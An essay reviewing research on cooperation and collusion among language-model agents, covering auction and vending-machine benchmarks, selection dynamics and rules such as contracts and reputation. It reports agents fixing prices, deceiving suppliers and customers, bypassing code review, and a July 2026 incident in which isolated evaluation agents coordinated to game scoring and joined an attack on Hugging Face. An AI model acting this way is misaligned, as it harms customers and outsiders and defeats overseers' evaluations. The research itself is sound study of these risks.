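*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) used language models as buyers as well as sellers, so the sellers' customers could refuse a price. Five sellers and five buyers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds, each told to maximise its own firm's profits. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers treated the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In some sessions the sellers could message one another once a round, but the prompt did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

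The researchers also tried two kinds of pressure on sellers that could send messages. One was a warning that anyone caught colluding would lose their trading licence. The other was a message from the chief executive threatening that sellers who failed to keep healthy profit margins would be "decommissioned". These are the results for GPT-4.1 sellers.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
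|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and licence warning | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and executive's threat | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, warning and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers with messages colluded to ask for higher prices but earned less, although the profit figures are very uncertain. Dividing profits by the average margin suggests that they completed roughly 43 trades, compared with 79 for sellers without messages. Every trade creates $20 of value, whatever the price, so the total gain fell from about $1,600 to about $860. Buyers bore most of that loss.

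The executive's threat affected prices much more clearly than the messages did, and the licence warning made almost no difference once the threat was present. A price slightly above $90 is weak evidence of collusion, because with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, every lot could trade at any price between $80 and $100.

Adding sellers is a traditional protection against cartels, and it helped in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). Agents running a small DeepSeek model settled into collusion after an average of 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four. With five, they did not settle into collusion within 1,000 rounds. But those sellers could not talk privately. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight profit-maximising agents had a private channel. One wrote in the first round that "a price war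 just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

The studies also used different models, so the private channel may not explain the whole difference. When Anthropic removed the channel, its agents still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching alone does not prove it, because sellers with identical goods and costs would also charge the same price, close to cost, if they competed fiercely.

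### Vending-Bench Arena

Simulated businesses give agents many more ways to make money than a pricing game does. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers by email, setting prices and answering complaints. According to the prompt, the model will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They may trade and work together, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

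*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), describes a July 2026 round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed at running vending machines. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks, which cost them $1.50, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight, so it matched the new price, and Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5. Sol would lose points on a cooperation benchmark for betraying its partners, but the betrayal was the only part of the arrangement that benefited customers, saving them one cent per drink.

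Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, did so in none of its four games and rejected the idea about thirty times in its reasoning. Both samples are small, and Opus 5.5's rivals did not collude either, so it may have had fewer invitations. An earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

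The newer models avoided cartels but were still dishonest. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get discounts from suppliers and refused refunds to customers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and kept goods it had not paid for. Measuring agents by their bank balance rewards all of this behavior, because customers' and suppliers' losses reduce the balance only if the agent loses business as a result.

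### Favours and the July 2026 incident

Agents can also harm outsiders while trying to be helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that work in a shared code repository, where a reviewer is supposed to approve changes. In its main example, Bob's agent makes a change as a favour to Alice's agent and breaks Dave's service. Across four models, agents bypassed the review to do favours in 58.8 percent of runs on the paper's own benchmark and in 95 percent of runs on an adapted version of CooperBench. These percentages include all such favours, whether or not they harmed anyone.

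A far more serious case happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity evaluation and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them made contact anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored. (The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, so the finer details are less certain than the overall picture.)

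Nobody had authorised the agents to coordinate like this, but by most measures they cooperated impressively. They divided up the work and shared what they learned. Some took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest, which meets even the strict definition of cooperation, where the agent must make a sacrifice. Their actions harmed Hugging Face and also OpenAI, which needed a valid evaluation. A discussion on the forum LessWrong about the investigation quotes one agent that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. A score based on helping the group would have penalised that agent.

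### Ways to count outsiders

The most direct correction is to add bystanders' payoffs to the total, as in the last column of the sellers' table. *Colosseum* (2026) takes a similar approach with teams that are supposed to share a goal. It measures how much a coalition gains and how far the whole team falls short of its best result, and compares both measurements with those from a control group without a secret channel.

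The total payoff can stay the same when harm only moves money from one side to the other. In the auction run by Agrawal and colleagues, sellers who charged $99 for every lot would leave buyers with almost nothing, yet each trade would still create $20. Testers should therefore report the outsiders' payoff as well as the total.

Paired tasks test whether an agent considers outsiders when deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose the two sellers face their dilemma twice, with the same possible profits each time. In one task they cooperate by raising prices, and in the other by sharing the cost of a warehouse, which doesn't change what customers pay. An agent that considers only its own and its partner's payoffs will act the same way in both. The difference can be measured by subtracting an agent's cooperation rate in the pricing task from its rate in the warehouse task. The result is 0 for an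 agent that always cooperates or never does, and 100 percentage points for one that cooperates only when customers don't pay more.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) comes close to this design. It offers competing agents secret tools for colluding, tells them that the result is unfair, and uses fair tools as a control. Such tests need careful wording, since a model may refuse a task because it is labelled "price-fixing" but readily raise prices when the label is absent.

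Neither method shows who wanted the harm. To find out, a tester needs to record whom each agent serves, what that person asked for and what the agent had permission to agree to. The executive in the auction demanded high margins, whereas Fish and colleagues asked their agents only for long-term profit, and OpenAI's agents had no permission to coordinate. Agents could therefore get similar cooperation scores by obeying instructions in one case and disregarding them in another.

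Such a record also helps establish who is responsible. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told an antitrust conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But the record can't replace a measure of harm, because a firm might give its agent full permission to join a cartel.

### When it is unclear who is affected

One objection to all these methods is that almost any cooperation leaves someone worse off, so if every loss counted as harm, hardly any cooperation would count as harmless. Two firms that share a warehouse may take business from a third. When two manufacturers' agents both order modestly, they avoid a bidding war that would have earned their supplier more.

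*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) counts collusion as harmful if even one agent outside the group ends up worse off. It leaves an external party, such as the platform's operator, to judge which actions are harmful. This gives a definite answer, but the operator may not be impartial, since a marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale might accept high prices.

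Benchmark designers have an easier task than regulators because they write the scenario. They can specify who is affected and set their payoffs before any model plays, then calculate the score for both a narrower and a wider group. Often both scores will lead to the same conclusion. For example, counting the firms that supply materials to the two sellers would not justify the $7 price, since those firms would also lose business when forty buyers dropped out. The ordering agents are a harder case because the two manufacturers gain 4 points between them by cooperating, and counting the supplier reverses the conclusion only if it loses more than 4.

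## How partners, selection and rules change cooperation

A firm can choose which model places its orders, but not which models its rivals use, and it may not control whether agents can see one another's records or sign binding contracts. All of these factors affect how much an agent cooperates. The mix of agents also changes over time as firms copy the ones that earn the most.

### Scripted partners, copies and other models

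Scripted partners, such as a program that plays tit-for-tat, follow the same rule with every model, which makes comparisons between models fair. A tester can also have them defect at a chosen moment to see what an agent does next. But simple scripts don't learn or bargain, so they can't show whether an agent would slowly teach a real partner to put up with bad treatment.

Self-play, in which a model plays with copies of itself, is simple to run and resembles a market where most firms use the same model, but it reveals little about how the model treats other partners. In the experiments of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, three larger models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves, and pairs of different larger models also kept cooperating. Cooperation collapsed when any of the three met Llama 3 8B, which almost always defected. Nobody could have predicted this collapse from the self-play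 scores, but it isn't necessarily a fault, because a reciprocator should stop cooperating with a defector.

Self-play also changes both sides of a game at once. *SocialGym* (2026) includes the party game Werewolf, in which a few hidden werewolves try to escape detection by the other players. Playing as the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89 percent of games against other models but only 37 percent against itself. The lower figure could mean that GPT-5-mini is good at catching werewolves. Similarly, two copies of a negotiator could reach a poor deal because both are stubborn or because both are weak.

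Cross-play, in which different models play each other, most closely resembles an open market. A model's results depend on its opponents, so they go out of date whenever developers release new models. Cross-play also requires many runs, since 25 models make 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three.

### Agents that keep paying their share

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used all three kinds of partner in one game. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys it all with probability *p*.

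An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone pays it, each ends with 20 units. If nobody pays anything, each can expect to end with 40 × (1 − *p*) units, which is more than 20 whenever *p* is below one half. The group should therefore pay only when the risk is above one half, and when *p* is zero, any payment is wasted.

The researchers first ran self-play at eleven levels of risk, from 0 to 100 percent. The best possible payoff, averaged over these levels, is 25.5 units per player.

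| Model | Average contribution at zero risk | Groups reaching the target | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Grok 4.20's groups succeeded as often as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's, but Grok gave away most of its money by paying into pools that were already full. The other four models paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games when the risk was 90 percent and in none when it was 10 percent.

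When asked separately, most of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) usually gave the right answer about whether paying or keeping the money would earn more, but they contributed almost the same amount either way. The prompt may partly explain this, since it said the group "must" reach the target and never gave the player a goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna began to pay little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

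Next, each model played with five scripted partners. If the partners never contribute, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the model's help. In both cases the model should keep everything, but no model did so consistently. Of 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played only 186 perfectly, and in all of those the best choice happened to be the equal share.

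That standard is harsh, because an agent that doesn't know its partners are scripts may reasonably contribute for a few rounds to encourage them. Contributing after the outcome is settled is harder to justify. With partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B still put in about 12 units after the target had become impossible, and Grok 4.20 put in about 11, while the other three models almost stopped. The prompt listed past contributions without a running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of the unneeded contributions in groups that had already succeeded. Overall, the models did respond to their partners, but in simple ways that hardly took the risk into account.

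Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, because each agent contributed exactly 2 units in almost every round. When one of the six was replaced by Qwen3-235B, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which leaves the pool at 118, short of the target. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which contributed slightly more than they needed to, could still reach the target with one Qwen3-235B agent among them.

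### How selection changes a population

Firms that see a competitor's agent earning more may switch to it. Replicator dynamics is a simple model of this process. At each step, a strategy's share of the population changes according to how its payoff compares with the average:

next share = present share × (strategy's payoff ÷ average payoff)

Suppose a large population consists of constant cooperators, constant defectors and tit-for-tat players, one third each. They meet at random for ten-round matches with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The table shows what the strategy in each row earns.

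| Strategy | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against tit-for-tat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 24.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23 |

The population average is 22.56 points, so the defectors' next share is 33.3 percent × 24.67 ÷ 22.56, or 36.5 percent. Tit-for-tat rises slightly to 34.0 percent, and constant cooperation falls to 29.6 percent. Repeating the calculation with the new shares gives the following.

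| Steps | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 41.3% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 13.5% | 20.6% | 66.0% |
| 20 | 13.8% | 0.4% | 85.8% |

The defectors' share grows at first because they earn 50 points from every constant cooperator they meet. This reduces the number of constant cooperators, so defectors more often meet each other, earning only 10 points, or tit-for-tat players, earning only 14. Tit-for-tat players earn 30 from each other. After two steps, tit-for-tat players earn slightly more than defectors, and after four, the defectors' share begins to fall.

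The starting mix of strategies can change the outcome. In a population of only defectors and tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat earns more than defection once it makes up about 6 percent of the population. Below that level, tit-for-tat players meet each other too rarely and die out. Constant cooperators can also allow defectors to return. Once the defectors are gone, constant cooperation and tit-for-tat earn the same, so constant cooperation can spread by chance. If it exceeds about 44 percent of the population, a few new defectors will earn more than everyone else.

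The cooperative outcome also depends on leaving out other strategies, because replicator dynamics only change the shares of strategies already in the population. The late defector described earlier, which plays tit-for-tat until round ten and then defects, earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, while tit-for-tat earns 30 against itself. Late defectors would therefore spread through a population of tit-for-tat players. After that, a strategy that defects in round nine could do even better.

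Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, found that the outcome also depended on the starting mix when older models wrote the strategies. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In populations of twelve, they repeatedly replaced a random player with a copy of another, with high scorers more likely to be copied. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in 14 percent of runs that started with equal numbers of each type, and in 66 percent of runs that started with eight aggressive players.

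### Four rules that can make cooperation pay

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues applied selection to language models and tested whether added rules could change which models win. They used the same six models, four dilemmas and instruction to maximise one's own points as in the single-round games described earlier. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 3 points, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0.

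Repetition keeps the same players together, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. The prompt shows them what happened in the last three rounds. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* compares this to a supplier that gives reliable service to keep a valuable customer.

With reputation, each player meets a new partner every round and sees that partner's recent history, much as online buyers see a seller's ratings. If an agent exploits one partner, the next may refuse to cooperate. CoopEval has one version that shows only the partner's own recent games and another that also shows the games of the partner's earlier partners, and so on. The extra history can help an agent tell whether a past defection was exploitation or a deserved punishment.

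Mediation lets players hand their decisions to a third party whose plan everyone knows in advance. Suppose the two ordering firms can delegate to a purchasing service. If both delegate, the service orders modestly for both, and each gets 2 points. If only one delegates, the service builds a reserve for that firm, so the other firm faces a defector and can get at most 1 point. A firm therefore has no reason to refuse when the other delegates.

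Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what they do. The ordering agents might agree that whoever builds a reserve pays the other 2 points. Cooperation is then the better choice whatever the other agent does. Against a cooperator, an agent gets 2 points by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 + 2 = 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out.

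The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each player proposed one, and all players voted on which proposal to use in the game. A contract took effect only if every player then accepted it.

### Scores before and after selection

Two of the three scores CoopEval gives each model are mean payoff and fitness. Mean payoff is what the model earns against an equal mix of all six models. Fitness is what it earns after 1,000 steps of selection, during which more successful models become more common. Selection uses a version of replicator dynamics that multiplies each model's share of the population by an exponential function of its payoff. The two scores can differ greatly. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest mean payoff and the second-lowest fitness.

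The remaining score, deviation ratings, ranks the models using a stable pattern of choices among hypothetical users who each choose a model. A model ranks highly if a user would lose little by switching to it. Adding a duplicate of one model doesn't change this ranking, but it would change the mean payoffs. The ranks of six models always average 3.5, so this score can compare models but not rules.

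To compare rules, the researchers averaged the models' payoffs on the scale used earlier, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The single-game columns show each game's average payoff on the same scale.

| Added rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | All four games | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
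| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, own history | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 | – |
| Reputation, wider history | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Reputation has no value after selection because partners change every round, so the researchers could not assign a payoff to each combination of models.

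Without an added rule, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, and payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other, and payoffs rose almost to the maximum. This is encouraging, but the population could only shift among six existing models, none of which was built to exploit the survivors the way the late defector exploits tit-for-tat.

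CoopEval scores measure how much a model earns for itself, so a generous model can score poorly. With contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice" under this rule. In the public goods game, its average was below what it would have earned if everyone had defected, although that figure is very uncertain.

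### Why the same guarantee gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four rules can support cooperation. If every player prefers an outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual cooperation over mutual defection, each rule allows an equilibrium in which the players get the better payoffs. With repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of further rounds. The proof relies on strategies that cooperate until someone breaks the pattern and then return to the worse equilibrium. For reputation, the main result requires the wider history, though a weaker version holds without it.

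The theorem establishes that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but players still have to find it. The rules differ greatly in how much players must assume about one another. Once everyone has accepted a good contract, cooperating is best whatever the others do. A mediator works if the other players delegate to it too. Repetition works only if the partner will reward cooperation and punish defection. Reputation requires even more, because strangers must reward and punish, and they must interpret the record the same way.

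The models' written explanations fit this account. Under reputation, 58 percent of them mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other rule. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde suggests that the rules differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a rule changes and what to do about it. That would also explain why showing the wider history reduced cooperation.

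Some results don't fit any account of rational play. In the prisoner's dilemma under reputation with own history, average payoffs rose from 1.32 to 1.54 points when the chance of another round fell from 90 to 70 percent, although a shorter expected game should make cooperation less attractive. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one option was best but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

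The ranking of the rules may also depend on the games and on how the researchers implemented each rule. In the stag hunt, where hunting the stag together is an equilibrium even without an added rule, reputation with own history came first, with an average of 4.96 points out of 5, and contracts came last among the added rules, with 4.33. Contracts and mediation also had an advantage because players voted on proposals, and one well-designed proposal was often enough for everyone. The reputation rules gave players no way to agree on what counts as good behaviour. Tewolde accepts that other versions of the rules could produce a different order.

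### Large groups and large populations

CoopEval's games have two or three players, but some resources have hundreds of users. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made larger groups practical by asking models to describe a complete strategy in words and then write code to carry it out. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game when told to favour the group and 512 when told to favour themselves. The games lasted twenty rounds. Players could not communicate and saw only how many others had cooperated, not who.

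The researchers first mixed selfish and group-favouring strategies from the same model in groups of up to 256. Groups generally did worse as the share of selfish strategies rose, but each model had different weak points. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, while payoffs in Claude's and GPT's groups dropped sharply once the share of group-favouring strategies fell to about 40 percent. With a shared resource that could run out, Gemini's groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy favoured the group.

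The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of someone earning more. The table gives the group's total payoff after about 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from 0 percent (the worst possible total) to 100 percent (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

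Small groups did better partly because some consisted, by chance, entirely of agents that favoured the group. These groups earned a lot, so other users copied their members. A group of 64 would very rarely consist entirely of such agents by chance.

In the public goods game, larger groups also gave players a stronger reason to defect, apart from the difficulty of organising many agents. The organiser doubled the pot, so for each unit contributed, a player got back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups need supporting institutions such as reputation systems or limits on what agents can do. They did not test any of these, and CoopEval's results suggest that reputation may be a poor choice for current models.

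In Huynh and colleagues' game, selection favoured better behaviour when the population was larger. This doesn't contradict the finding above, because they changed the number of agents competing to be copied and kept each group at six players. With only six agents in total, all of them play in the same group. Whoever pays least always earns more than the others in that group, so selection favoured Qwen3-235B, even though it often made the whole group fail. At 90 percent risk, groups chosen this way reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if the model was picked at random.

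With thirty agents, most of an agent's competitors are in other groups, so an agent that makes its own group fail puts itself at a disadvantage. Selection then favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50 or 90 percent. This change occurred with as few as seven or eight agents. At 10 percent risk, Qwen3-235B won in both cases. A company that compares agents only with their own teammates may therefore promote the ones that contribute least.

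### Telling agents how similar they are

Copies of one model have an unusual reason to cooperate. If two agents always make the same choice, they either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better when both cooperate. Some philosophers reject this argument because an agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's, so defecting is still better for the agent whatever the partner does. Others think an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

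Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, worked out what this second view implies when the similarity is imperfect. Suppose that when one agent in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma switches its action, the other switches too with probability *b*. If both plan to cooperate, an agent that switches to defecting earns 1 point with probability *b* and 3 points otherwise, or 3 − 2*b* on average. Continuing to cooperate earns 2, which is better when *b* is above one half. If both plan to defect, an agent that switches to cooperating earns 2*b* on average instead of 1, which is also better when *b* is above one half. High similarity therefore makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium and stops mutual defection from being one, but only for agents that accept this way of reasoning.

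The researchers gave nine models a similarity score between 0 and 100 percent before one round of the game. Six of them, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose largely at random. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 percent of the time at a score of 80, but it never cooperated at 100.

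Most of the models in the follow-up tests largely ignored where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told in the prompt that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly identified such scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100 percent, they still cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively.

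When the similarity scores came from real comparisons, cooperation depended on who did the comparing. Software compared the models' answers on a benchmark of very difficult academic questions and found that they often differed. Given those scores, the models achieved only about 2 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. When they read one another's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, they greatly overestimated how alike they were and achieved about 62 percent. A dishonest agent could present a false score and then defect, so the method needs a trustworthy source for the score.

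### Rules or good dispositions

Tewolde argues for improving the rules for how agents interact, because a platform's designer often can't control the agents' goals. Developers can train a model to be considerate, and users can instruct it to be, but not all of them will. Competition may also eliminate considerate agents, as it did GPT-4o in CoopEval when no rule was added. With a good contract, cooperating benefits even a selfish agent.

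The results support this where someone can enforce the rules. Enforcement in CoopEval took no effort and never failed, since the software carried out every payment and every mediator kept to its published plan. Real agents would need someone to observe what each of them did, settle disputes and collect from those who refuse to pay. Their owners would also need a form of payment that both sides value. Reputation needs less central enforcement, but other agents must then do the punishing, at some loss to themselves, and an agent that leaves this to the others is taking advantage of them.

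Rules also leave bad equilibria in place, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. If every agent expects the others to defect and to reject any contract, none can gain by behaving differently on its own. Dispositions therefore still matter, because an agent that is willing to cooperate first, or to accept a fair proposal from a stranger, can help a group reach the better equilibrium. The same rule can also work very differently depending on the model. Under mediation, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.868, while GPT-4o averaged 0.243.

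A rule that makes cooperation profitable can also make collusion profitable. In the earlier example of two sellers, a contract could require a seller who charges $4 to pay the other $150. Each seller would then earn more by charging $7, whatever the other charged, and the buyers would lose $220. Because of the risk of collusion, Tewolde recommends checking whom a rule harms before calling it a success. Tewolde also proposes that designers publish "mechanism cards" listing a rule's guarantees, test results and observed safety failures.

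No contract can cover everything that matters between two firms. The ordering agents could agree on quantities, because the supplier's invoices would show whether they had kept to them. A contract requiring each to warn the other promptly of a coming shortage would be much harder to write, because neither could easily prove what the other knew or when. For things like shortage warnings, each firm still depends on how the other's agent tends to behave.

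## Whether test scores predict behaviour in real use

A firm that wants to know how another firm's agent will behave may have little to go on except test scores. Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation argued in 2025 that scores from classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma are a poor guide, for four reasons:

- The games are much simpler than real dealings. More complex tests are hard to interpret, because a model's general reasoning ability also affects the result.
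- Models react to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, and they have probably met the classic games in their training data.
- Models don't pursue goals very consistently, so what looks like cooperation may not reflect any strategy.
- Models may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

Evidence from 2026 strongly supports the objection about wording. It is more mixed on the others.

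### Stories, payoffs and layout

In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari had three early models play four one-shot games in five settings, such as dealing with a friend or the leader of a foreign country. GPT-3.5's choices depended mainly on the setting and little on the payoffs. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs, but it recognised only two of the four games. LLaMa-2's choices reflected both the payoffs and the setting.

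Many newer models still react to how a game is presented. Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their high-stakes stories without changing the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the share of outcomes that were best for the group fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the share that were Nash equilibria rose by 7.7. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small models accounted for most of the change, with falls of 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast moved in the opposite direction.

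Neither version gives a model's "true" cooperation rate. The version with numbers is probably closer to the work of a purchasing agent that uses price lists, and the plain story is closer to the work of an agent that advises a minister.

Even the layout of a prompt can change how often agents cooperate. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that they were strategic and wanted to maximise their payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, keeping the meaning the same. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. Layout made a difference of about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek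 would have made layout seem harmless. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds, by contrast, had little effect on GPT-5.2.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared changes of content with changes of presentation in twelve models with downloadable weights, most of them small. Changes of content, such as giving the agent a selfish persona or asking it to reason step by step, significantly altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Presenting the same information differently did so in only 8 of 71. This is somewhat reassuring, but some of those eight effects were very large. For example, reversing the order of the two listed actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

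### The size of the numbers and the language of the prompt

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number doesn't change which choice is better, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should behave as before. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each between two copies of the same model. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across these factors.

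| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% |

Grok 4.20 was the least cooperative of the five models at one payoff scale and the most cooperative at another, so a benchmark with a single set of payoffs could have ranked it first or last. The five-model average varied by only about 15 points because some models became more cooperative as the numbers grew while others became less so. The largest changes came among the smallest payoffs. This may be partly because models see such small decimals less often in games, but the experiment was not designed to find the cause. If the effect carries over to real work, an agent that places orders for a firm could behave differently depending on whether the firm's software lists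 costs in dollars or in millions of dollars.

Han and colleagues ran every game in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. For each model, the effect of payoff size was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model. However, the researchers contradicted themselves in the Chinese and Arabic prompts by describing the payoffs as penalties but telling the agent to maximise its reward. They therefore treat the five versions as five different prompts, and don't attribute the differences to language or culture.

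Each prompt also told the agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. The story was a police interrogation, so a model might have interpreted "cooperative" as helpful to the police, which in the classic story means betraying one's partner. But that can't be the whole explanation, because at larger scales Claude and Gemini cooperated more when the prompt called them cooperative.

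### Games that models already know

A model that has read many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma may repeat the textbook answer without working anything out. Lorè and Heydari pointed out that ChatGPT would answer correctly when asked about the dilemma by name, but might not when given the same problem without the name. Some researchers therefore hide which game the model is playing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, never names the game to the model or mentions a prison.

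Neutral labels for the options also help, as the "Circle" and "Square" experiment described earlier showed. But a table of four payoffs is itself familiar to models, which may be why they almost always defected when Cobben and colleagues gave them only the payoffs. A bare payoff table is therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring the effect of a story.

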